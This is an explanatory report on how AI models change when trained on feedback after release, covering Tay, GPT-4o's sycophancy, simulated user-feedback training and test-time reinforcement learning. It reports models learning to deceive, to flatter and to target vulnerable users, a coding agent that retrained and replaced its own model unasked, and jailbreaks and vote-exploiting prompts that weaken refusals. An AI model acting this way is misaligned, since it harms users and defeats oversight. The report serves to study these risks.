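A model would probably learn more slowly from real users than from simulated ones. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) had an AI model judge whether each piece of feedback was relevant, informative, specific and possible to act on. Simulated feedback met all four criteria in 97.0 per cent of tasks, and real feedback in 50.4 per cent. The gap hardly narrowed when they compared similar kinds of task. Their method separates corrections that any good answer should reflect from preferences that apply only sometimes. Training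 a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model this way on 15,000 real examples raised its score by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval. More than half of each gain came from a second adapter that can trigger a revision of the first answer, which takes extra computation. The model's MMLU-Pro score fell by 0.1 points. Li and colleagues point out that the conversations included little knowledge-intensive reasoning, so the model could learn little about it from them.

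### Lyft's constantly changing estimates

The ride-hailing company Lyft updates part of its matching system within seconds. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe the method, which Lyft adopted everywhere it operates in 2021. The system estimates V(s), the amount a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. After a match it updates the estimate:

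V(s) ← V(s) + α (r + γ^d V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the fare, s′ is where and when the trip will end, d is the trip's duration, α is the step size, and γ is a discount on later earnings. Suppose a driver in Oakland at 7 am can expect to earn $225. A $45 trip takes the driver to San Francisco, where the estimate is $200. Ignoring the discount, the trip is worth $245, which is $20 more than expected. With a step size of 0.1, the Oakland estimate rises to $227. Every few seconds, Lyft uses the latest estimates to match waiting riders with available drivers. The estimates are weighted sums of factors such as area, time and type of vehicle. Lyft decided against a neural network because it would not be transparent enough for such a critical system.

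Lyft tested the new method by switching it on and off for whole regions, because an ordinary A/B test would not work when both groups of riders draw on the same drivers. The switching was mostly random, and Lyft reversed the pattern the following week. The market took two or three hours to settle after each switch, so the periods had to last more than four hours. With the new method on, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13 per cent, cancellations by riders fell by 3 per cent, and five-star ratings rose by 1 per cent. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at over $30 million a year.

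The older method did not estimate drivers' future earnings in this way, so the 13 per cent combines the benefit of looking ahead with the benefit of updating live. To separate the two, Lyft would have needed to test a third method that looked ahead using the previous week's estimates. Live updates can also keep a system accurate as conditions change without making it steadily better, as they did in Miami. The estimates there climbed at New Year, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, and returned to the previous week's pattern within days.

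### Robots that practise

The largest gains come from robots. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, took a model that controls two robot arms and trained it on its own attempts at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π*0.6*). People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes took over the controls to correct a mistake.

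A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. Suppose it predicts 100 steps, then predicts 30 after the robot has taken another 50. The robot is then 20 steps ahead of expectation, so its actions in that stretch get an advantage of +20. Each action goes into the training data with a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. The model learns to reproduce both kinds of action, and in use the operator asks for positive ones. Failed attempts still contribute to training as examples of what the negative label means.

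Compared with a version fine-tuned only on human demonstrations, the final model completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour, and failed about half as often. Amin and colleagues also followed two tasks round by round. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised output by 50 per cent. On boxes, with 960 attempts per round, output fell after the first round, then reached twice its starting level after the second. A separate test targeted one fault, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

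The robots probably improved more than the software products because they started with more obvious mistakes and because a person judged whether each attempt had succeeded. This took human labor, since people had to label the attempts and reset the scene. The company retrained the model in batches, not while the robot worked. Each round restarted from the original pre-trained checkpoint and used all the data collected so far. Amin and colleagues found that this helped to avoid drift between rounds, though they think continuing from the latest model might also work.

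### Composer 2, Composer 2.5 and the missing test scores

Cursor has since released two larger upgrades, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. Cursor made Composer 2 by giving an existing model further pretraining and then large-scale RL, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, identifies the existing model as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and stresses that the training closely imitated the real Cursor environment. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the second upgrade's improvement to more training, more complex RL environments and new learning methods.

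Cursor's *Composer*, the product's home page, gives Composer 2.5 a score of 63.2 per cent on CursorBench, up from 52.2 for Composer 2, and 69.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 61.7. These gains reflect every change between the two releases, so they do not isolate the effect of live use. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. The home page still describes shipping an improved checkpoint several times a day. It also says that Cursor is now called Grok Build and that a much larger model is in training with SpaceXAI.

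At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could release about 1,750 a year. It tests each one before deployment, but its home page gives scores only for named releases. None of the other operators' accounts gives both capability and safety results for every version that reached users. Amin and colleagues come closest on capability, reporting success rates and output after each of two rounds. Han and colleagues scored both of their heart-trained versions for safety before the live test, and both did worse than the baseline.

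## How fast can users' reactions change a chat assistant?

Composer's users usually find out whether its code works, but people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel, a business idea or a political belief often don't find out whether the answer was good. They may approve of a bad answer because it is pleasant to read. In April 2025, an update that drew on such approval made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. In simulations, a few rounds of training on users' approval taught a small model to lie and to encourage drug use. Both were changes in propensity, and neither shows how fast a live chatbot would change if it trained continuously. Microsoft's Tay is the usual example of a chatbot that users corrupted within hours, but its weights may not have changed at all.

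### Tay's sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in conversation. It imitated an American teenager and replied to people who wrote to it on Twitter. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers first trained Tay on anonymised public data and lines by professional comedians, and meant it to pick up more language from its conversations. Microsoft promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in NPR's *Microsoft chatbot snafu shows our robot overlords aren't ready yet* (2016).

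The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructs the day from posts on Twitter and the message board 4chan, without giving a time zone. At 11:00 a 4chan user started a thread about Tay, and for nearly six hours users there tried to provoke it more or less at random, to little effect. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on a command, "repeat after me", that made Tay post any text that followed it. Five minutes later, instructions were on 4chan. Tay signed off just past midnight, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), and Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours of its release. By then Tay had posted more than 95,000 tweets, about 100 a minute, far more than staff could have checked one by one. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

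A model can repeat a sentence on request without any change to its weights. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and concluded that many of the nastiest were repeated this way. Other tweets were not copies, such as Tay's reply to a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay said Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Within 15 hours, it also called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism.

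Accounts differ on whether users had taught Tay such things. IEEE Spectrum says the bot learned some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted. Its example is the Gervais reply, but it cites no earlier message from which Tay could have learned the remark. Exploring Possibility Space first made a similar claim, then withdrew it after finding no sign that Tay had reused the text people fed it. On this view, the Gervais reply is the sort of faulty sentence that a program drawing on a large body of text produces without being taught it by users. That explanation seems at least as good as IEEE Spectrum's. The contradictory remarks about feminism also look more like replies to different prompts than a lasting shift.

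Microsoft declined to tell NPR how it had written Tay's algorithm. The closest thing to an official answer came in October 2020, when Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems. Microsoft announced it in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). The catalogue's *Case Studies Page* states that Tay used its interactions with Twitter users as training data. A MITRE entry that PromptRiskDB reproduces adds that Tay's algorithms learned the abuse and repeated it to innocent users.

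Tay's users changed what it posted during those sixteen hours, but the public record, including both entries, does not establish whether any of the model's weights changed. A bot that stored users' phrases and searched them for replies would have behaved in much the same way.

The blog also quotes a developer whose own chatbot did become "casually racist" a day or two after going live. The developer traced the change to one abusive user, left the bot running, and still saw occasional racist remarks months later. This is only one anecdote, but it matches what people usually assume happened to Tay.

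### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI explained its own problem with sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in more detail in two posts, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). GPT-4o was a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. After the April update, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The earlier version could presumably have done all this on request, so the update changed a propensity rather than a capability.

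OpenAI trains such models by RL on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's answers. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a modest change in weighting can do this. A user describes a poor business plan, and the model can answer frankly or with praise. The primary reward is 0.8 for the frank answer and 0.6 for praise, while the thumbs reward is 0.4 for the frank answer and 0.9 for praise. If the primary reward counts for 90 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.63. If it counts for 70 per cent, praise scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68, and every later training step on such questions pushes the model towards flattery.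 OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

OpenAI also has not shown that the votes alone caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem in combination. OpenAI's first post describes the votes as a normal part of how it shapes its models, while its second describes them as an additional reward in this update. Willison, in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the votes this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years.

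Before the launch, nearly all the test results looked good. The offline tests, which run a candidate model on fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, but no launch test measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group of people who received the new model seemed to like it. This was to be expected, because OpenAI's A/B tests are based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and the company had just trained the model to get better votes.

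Some of the expert testers who talk with each candidate model before launch warned that its behaviour felt slightly off. They had not been explicitly told to check for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. This softened much of the effect without changing the weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users had the old model back by Tuesday 29 April and paying users were due to follow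 that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

These dates show how fast OpenAI noticed and reversed the change, but not how fast users' reactions produced it. GPT-4o was not learning from people as they talked to it. OpenAI had trained the new version beforehand and does not say how long that took. This routine update, one of five major ones since May 2024, changed the model's manner for everyone, although OpenAI had expected it to be so subtle that it did not announce it.

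A continual-training pipeline would leave less time to monitor each update. On Composer's five-hour cycle, OpenAI could have released about ten more checkpoints during the two days it spent monitoring GPT-4o. Each could have been trained on users' approval of the flattering versions before it.

### Training on simulated approval

Five months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had simulated what repeated training on thumbs votes might do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. The simulated users were language models with prompts that described how to react. In each round, they talked to the latest version of the model and gave some conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model with KTO, a method that needs only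 single answers marked good or bad. They generated 128,000 opening situations across four settings.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to do something harmful | To encourage it, including violence, theft and drug use |
| Booking help | A request for a ticket, when the booking tool has failed out of sight | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
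| Advice on actions | Doubt about trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | A political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model behaved well, apart from giving some bad advice on actions and often agreeing with users' politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme until users' satisfaction stopped rising. The model could learn to lie without examples, because training reinforced slightly more pleasing answers that it produced by chance. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems.

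In those first runs every user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy conversations because many people value an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the users sensible and left a minority who were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else proper advice. It still learned to target them when the descriptions did not say they were gullible.

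A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose harmful encouragement scores +1 with the vulnerable 2 per cent of users and −1 with everyone else, and sensible advice scores the reverse. Giving everyone sensible advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while giving everyone harmful encouragement averages −0.96. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it likes averages 1.00. Training therefore favours targeting, but a company watching average satisfaction would see it rise by only 0.04.

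Two attempts to prevent the harm worked poorly. One mixed standard safety examples into every round, as a developer might do anyway because fine-tuning can erode refusals. Even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The other used GPT-4o-mini to judge each conversation and remove the problematic ones from training. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage the user from travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

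Some filters failed even though they identified harm correctly. For therapy conversations and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed none when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples improved the models' scores on these tests but did not remove the harmful advice. Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a dependable check either. When the researchers let a trained model write private notes before it answered, it almost always used them to justify the harmful advice as good for the user.

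It is uncertain how far the results apply to real people. The researchers wrote the prompts that determined what the simulated users would reward, and they acknowledge that the set-up for advice on actions was unrealistic. They did not run the experiment on real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. The finding about small minorities depends less on realism than the others, since it requires only a few people who reward bad advice. The rounds also have no fixed length in days. A few could take less than a day in a pipeline like Cursor's, or most of a year at the rate OpenAI was updating GPT-4o.

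### What later studies found

Later work has cast doubt on the idea that people's preferences are the main origin of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every checkpoint of models whose developers have published the whole training process. It appeared mainly in pre-training, when a model first learns to predict text, and in supervised fine-tuning, both of which come before training on preferences. This fits OpenAI's belief that its primary reward had been limiting sycophancy in GPT-4o. GPT-4o may already have had the tendency, and the update may have weakened that limit.

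Live feedback could still be a cause despite this finding. Preference training usually relies on annotators who compare pairs of answers, and they have less reason to enjoy flattery than the person being flattered. The chatbot that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions from real users is closer to the GPT-4o case, and its helpfulness scores fell as the hearts increased.

A change in manner can also affect accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), fine-tuning models to sound warmer raised their rate of wrong answers by 7.60 percentage points, or by 10.98 points when the user's prompt included a belief. The models may still have known the right answers. The study used deliberate fine-tuning to make the models warmer, so it doesn't measure how quickly users' votes would have the same effect.

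An experiment with a live chat assistant that keeps updating from its conversations would measure how fast users' reactions can change it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements from reinforcement learning on users' histories and natural comments, but its experiments used a fixed collection of conversations. It proposes a continually updated assistant as the next step and predicts major gains from it.

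### A reward that spread goblins

OpenAI's later models had a habit of mentioning goblins that began with a reward the company designed, not with users retraining the models. The case shows how a small preference in one reward can spread beyond its intended setting. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, a playful mentor, and OpenAI trained its models to adopt it. OpenAI later found that the reward for nerdy style favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, answers with these words tended to score higher than answers to the same problem without them, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

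OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and the company began checking the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word "goblin" to be included in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" had risen by 52 per cent. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not investigate further until an even larger increase came with GPT-5.4.

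This time OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personalities. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. But a third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy setting, where the reward had never applied.

To find out how they got there, OpenAI measured how often the model used the two words during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 1 to 3 in 100 answers with the instructions, they might have risen from 1 to 3 in 10,000 without them. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so training one affected the other. Some of the model's answers then went into the data for later supervised fine-tuning, which could make it use the words even more.

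OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, although it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction against the habit. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that the public learned of this instruction from Codex files on GitHub. OpenAI explained it later, on 29 April.

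The habit was mostly harmless, and it was unusually easy to trace because anyone can count how often a word appears. If the reward had instead favoured slightly overconfident answers, counting a single word would not have revealed the problem.

### How long detection took

| Case | Signal | What changed | Time to visible change | Time to reversal | How it was caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Messages on Twitter | Its posts; any change in weights is unproven | Hours | Offline within 16 hours of release | Abusive posts in public view |
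| GPT-4o, 2025 | Thumbs votes, added to other rewards | Propensity to flatter and agree | Clear to OpenAI three days after rollout began | New instructions on day three; rollback from day four to day five | Users' feedback and monitoring after launch |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Simulated thumbs votes | Propensity to manipulate and deceive | A few training rounds | None tested; prevention worked only in part | Researchers' checks on conversations like those used in training |
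| Goblins, 2025–26 | OpenAI's reward for nerdy style | Propensity to mention creatures | Measured soon after GPT-5.1's launch | About four months until Nerdy's retirement; GPT-5.5 still needed a fix | Users' complaints, then word counts |

No test before release stopped the change from reaching users in any of the three public cases. Public reaction exposed Tay, and ChatGPT users helped expose the other two. Cursor found through monitoring that Composer was asking too many clarifying questions, but a company can catch a problem this way only if it has thought to measure the right thing.

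How quickly a company detects a change also depends on who notices it and whether they mind. GPT-4o's flattery reached a very large audience at once, and OpenAI recognised the problem in a weekend. The goblins appeared in few answers and mostly amused people, so they lasted for months. Harm aimed at 2 per cent of users could last longer still if those users liked the answers, and their thumbs-up votes would make the model look better. To find such harm, the company would have to read the affected users' conversations, but it could not identify those users from average ratings.

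## When does learning after release make a model worse or less safe?

A model can get worse after release even without bad votes from users. It may train on its own mistakes, on harmful requests mixed in with ordinary ones, or on harmless examples that happen to teach it to refuse less. Training on its own mistakes does the most damage when the model is weak and the questions are hard. Refusals are easier to damage and can start to weaken after training on 200 ordinary examples, though training on mathematics alone usually leaves them intact.

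### When the majority is wrong

TTRL rewards a model for agreeing with the most common of its own answers. Suppose it writes 16 solutions to a problem. Seven reach the same wrong answer, five reach the right one, and four give various other answers. Each of the seven gets an advantage of about +1.13, and each of the five correct solutions gets −0.88, so the wrong answer becomes more common. The penalty for a correct solution grows as more of the 16 agree on the wrong answer, reaching −1.29 when ten agree and −3.87 when 15 do. Once all 16 agree, every advantage is zero, and training on this problem can no longer bring the right answer back.

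A vote among a frozen model's answers would also produce the wrong answer to this question, but the model would still write the right answer about five times in 16.

Taking more samples does not solve the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of error. The model's most likely answer may be right but lose the vote by chance, or the most likely answer may itself be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, where each sample is right with probability ρ, the chance that a vote of m samples misses the model's most likely answer is at most

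exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

A larger m makes the vote less likely to go wrong by chance, but when the model's most likely answer is wrong, it also makes that answer more likely to win. With ρ = 0.4, a vote of 15 samples picks the wrong answer about 79 per cent of the time, and a vote of 63 samples about 95 per cent. The problem generally can't be detected from the model's own answers, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

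Wang and colleagues ran TTRL on five models and six tests, and scored the last checkpoint of each run because an operator without an answer key would not know when to stop training. Scores rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four, and training collapsed in the other three. In the worst completed run, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 39.5 to 10.9 per cent on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 72.4 to 76.1 per cent on the same questions. On AIME 2025, where the smaller model's most common answer was almost never right, its answers became nearly unanimous while its accuracy fell to zero.

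### Losses behind a rising average

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, May 2026) tracked results on individual problems during training. Across three models, 44.5 per cent of problems were solved throughout, results worsened on 21.6 per cent, and only 0.7 per cent went from unsolved to solved.

Lin and colleagues also looked at the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B ended up getting wrong. At the start of training, the correct answer won the vote on these about 58 per cent of the time. By the final third, it almost never won. The "extinction window" is the early period in which the correct answer can still recover. To detect it, they track the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer has changed since the previous step, which can be calculated without an answer key. The flip rate rises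 while answers compete, then drops as one takes over, and test accuracy falls only after that.

The size of these losses is doubtful. Lin and colleagues report in one place that 53.8 per cent of Llama's MATH-500 problems got worse and in another that 60.2 per cent did, with an average loss of 63 points on each. Yet the model's overall score rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent. If the losses and the overall score both measured single answers, nearly all the remaining problems would have had to change from unsolved to solved. The losses make more sense as changes in the majority vote. Wang and colleagues, using a different training set-up, found that the same model still solved about 90 per cent of the MATH-500 problems that its first majority vote had solved. Stronger models also lost less in Lin and colleagues' runs, where 13.8 per cent of problems got worse for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8 per cent for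 Qwen3-4B.

Several methods try to protect correct minority answers without outside help. In *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Huang and Li (2026) base the reward on how common an answer is and how confident the model was in writing it, so an answer with four votes against seven still earns some reward. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 19.8 per cent on AIME 2024 with this method, compared with 15.8 per cent with TTRL. Lin and colleagues weaken updates while the flip rate is high, give common minority answers a small reward, and skip some problems where the vote was contested but has since settled on one answer. Llama's average over four tests rose from 24.1 to 29.2 per cent, and Qwen3-4B's from 57.6 to 59.7. Wang and colleagues train more cautiously when the vote is split. The small Qwen model scored 45.3 per cent on the MMLU-Pro questions with their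 method, compared with 10.9 per cent with TTRL, but two of the method's 30 runs still collapsed.

### Checking answers with a tool

An outside check can expose a confident mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, March 2026) uses a second model to turn each solution into a short Python program, run it, and compare the result with the solution's answer. A solution that passes counts as five votes instead of one. Suppose that three of the five right solutions in the first example pass, and so does one of the seven wrong ones. The right answer then wins by 17 votes to 11.

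Tool checking beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and test. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8 to 20.8 per cent, or one and a half more questions out of 30. Each model's average over three tests rose by 1.5 to 2.9 points. On a set of logic puzzles, TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1 to 48.6 per cent, while training with a logic solver as the checker raised it to 78.5 per cent.

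Part of the benefit is available without training. A frozen Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also scored 20.8 per cent on AIME by taking a tool-checked vote over 16 answers, although it used 59 times as many tokens per question. On MATH-500, the same method scored only 65.5 per cent, while the trained model scored 74.6 per cent with single answers.

Even a checker that judged only 73 per cent of solutions correctly helped, because passing the check gave a solution extra votes but did not alone decide the pseudo-label. Rejecting every solution that failed the check worked less well. With a checker of only half a billion parameters, however, the pseudo-labels became less stable than under plain voting.

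### When harmful requests enter the stream

A public service that trains on every request it receives will train on harmful ones as well as ordinary ones. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues tested this in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026), using five small Qwen and Llama models already trained to follow instructions. They ran TTRL on AMC mathematics questions, either alone or mixed with other prompts, some of which were jailbreaks (requests written to get past a model's refusals) and others harmless instructions.

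The first number in each table cell is the percentage of prompts from one jailbreak collection that succeeded, and the second is the AMC score as a percentage.

| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | With jailbreaks added | With harmless instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 27 / 8.0 | 24 / 14.8 | 5 / 10.7 | 38 / 14.4 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 22 / 24.0 | 21 / 37.7 | 10 / 35.0 | 25 / 33.7 |
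| Llama, 1 billion | 9 / 6.2 | 7 / 10.8 | 2 / 6.1 | 22 / 6.2 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 5 / 22.0 | 4 / 31.5 | 1 / 18.1 | 20 / 16.9 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1 / 6.5 | 1 / 14.0 | 1 / 9.0 | 3 / 9.5 |

Training on mathematics alone left safety roughly unchanged. Across three jailbreak collections and five models, 14 of the 15 success rates changed by six percentage points or less, and the other improved by 30 points.

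Adding jailbreaks made most models refuse more, because TTRL strengthens whatever a model already tends to do. Jailbreak success rates fell in 13 of 15 combinations and rose in one, from 82 to 94 per cent, where the larger Qwen model already complied with most of the prompts. This asymmetry arises partly because the program takes the last word of each response as the "answer" to vote on. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, so they win the vote easily, while harmful responses end in many different ways.

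The extra refusals came with weaker performance in mathematics. In all 15 combinations, the model scored 1.5 to 14.0 points lower in mathematics than it did after training on mathematics alone. In eight of the nine Llama combinations, it finished below its untrained score. Khattar and colleagues found that the Llama models reused stock phrases whatever the question, and that the smallest often gave 0 as its answer.

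Training on harmless instructions had the opposite effect on safety. All five models complied with more jailbreaks, probably because the training rewarded them for following instructions. The smallest Qwen model's jailbreak rate rose from 27 to 38 per cent, but it scored only 0.4 points lower in mathematics than it did after mathematics-only training, so an operator who tracked only the mathematics score would have missed the rise in jailbreaks.

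Prompts designed to exploit the vote did the most harm. They raised the attack success rate on the 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 1 to 45 per cent and cut the model's AMC score to 3.3. The attack was unreliable, though, and in a second version the success rate on the same model rose for 100 steps and then fell back to its starting level.

### How much bad data does it take?

Khattar and colleagues added roughly 50 jailbreaks, 60 per cent as many as there were mathematics questions, so about three prompts in eight were harmful. Training on millions of pooled requests would dilute so few jailbreaks, but training separately on each customer's small batch would not. In some early runs a larger share of jailbreaks had a larger effect, but this did not hold for every model and collection.

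The simplest filter gave no reward when the majority answer was not a number. When the stream contained ordinary jailbreaks, it prevented both the change in refusals and the drop in math performance for the smallest Qwen model. But the prompts designed to exploit the vote bypassed the filter on both Qwen models.

People who supply feedback have more direct control over what a model learns than people who supply only prompts, because their votes become the reward. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, feedback from a vulnerable 2 per cent of users was enough to teach a model to treat them badly. Those users voted sincerely, so the experiment does not show how many accounts a deliberate attacker would need.

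An attacker's share of all votes may also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 votes a day, of which 40 concern a particular medicine. An attacker who adds one vote on that medicine from each of 60 accounts casts only 0.06 per cent of all votes, but 60 per cent of those that shape what the chatbot says about it. A filter that flags unusual users or topics is more likely to catch this than one that monitors the daily total.

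### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Supervised fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, as the harmless instructions did in the TTRL experiment. The best measurement is by Cao, Lyu and colleagues, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026). They used five harmless datasets to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of the 138, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

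The kind of data mattered more than its subject. Cao and colleagues trained 21 adapters for their seven main models on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers. Refusals weakened in all 21, by a median of 22 points. Even ordinary coding instructions weakened refusals in 15 of 21, while school mathematics problems from GSM8K did so in only one model. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7 per cent of harmful requests before this training, 34 to 59 per cent after adapter training on general or coding instructions, and 54 to 84 per cent after full fine-tuning on them.

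These models could still recognise a harmful request. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests from the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions. Using activity at the end of the user's request, the classifier separated the two kinds about as well in every version as in the original. Using activity at the last token before the answer, it kept a median of 38 per cent of its original separation in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87 per cent in the others.

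A likely explanation is that whether a model refuses depends heavily on the opening words of its answer. Every Alpaca example goes straight from an instruction to a helpful answer, so training makes helpful openings more likely after any request, including those the model still represents as harmful. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the change they measured causes the weaker refusals or only accompanies them. In a typical run that weakened refusals, compliance had already risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after 25 of the 200 training steps, or 200 examples.

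Training on narrow, checkable tasks is safer, but it can still weaken a model's safeguards. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that models trained by RL with a verifier on mathematics and coding kept their safeguards on five tests with adversarial prompts. Its theoretical argument relies on a penalty that keeps the model's output probabilities near their old values. Khattar and colleagues used no such penalty, and safety still held when their models practised only mathematics. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in two models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, kept refusing harmful requests after training on GSM8K in Cao and colleagues' experiment, so details of the training evidently matter as well as the dataset.

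An AI agent can also decide to fine-tune a model. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a coding agent that retrained and replaced its own underlying model during routine maintenance, without anyone asking it to.

### Misconduct that spreads from a narrow task

Emergent misalignment is a broader change, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads a model to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first showed it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the copies completed neutral sentences. Given a sentence about being betrayed by someone, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure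 code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

GPT-4o became worse on all six tests, most of all on deception, where its two copies differed by 23.1 percentage points. Of the 12 open models, only two showed the effect in both training runs, and three others showed it in one. The two that showed it in both, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and a Qwen model (235 billion), were the largest chat models in the set. If size is the reason, results from small models understate the risk for frontier models.

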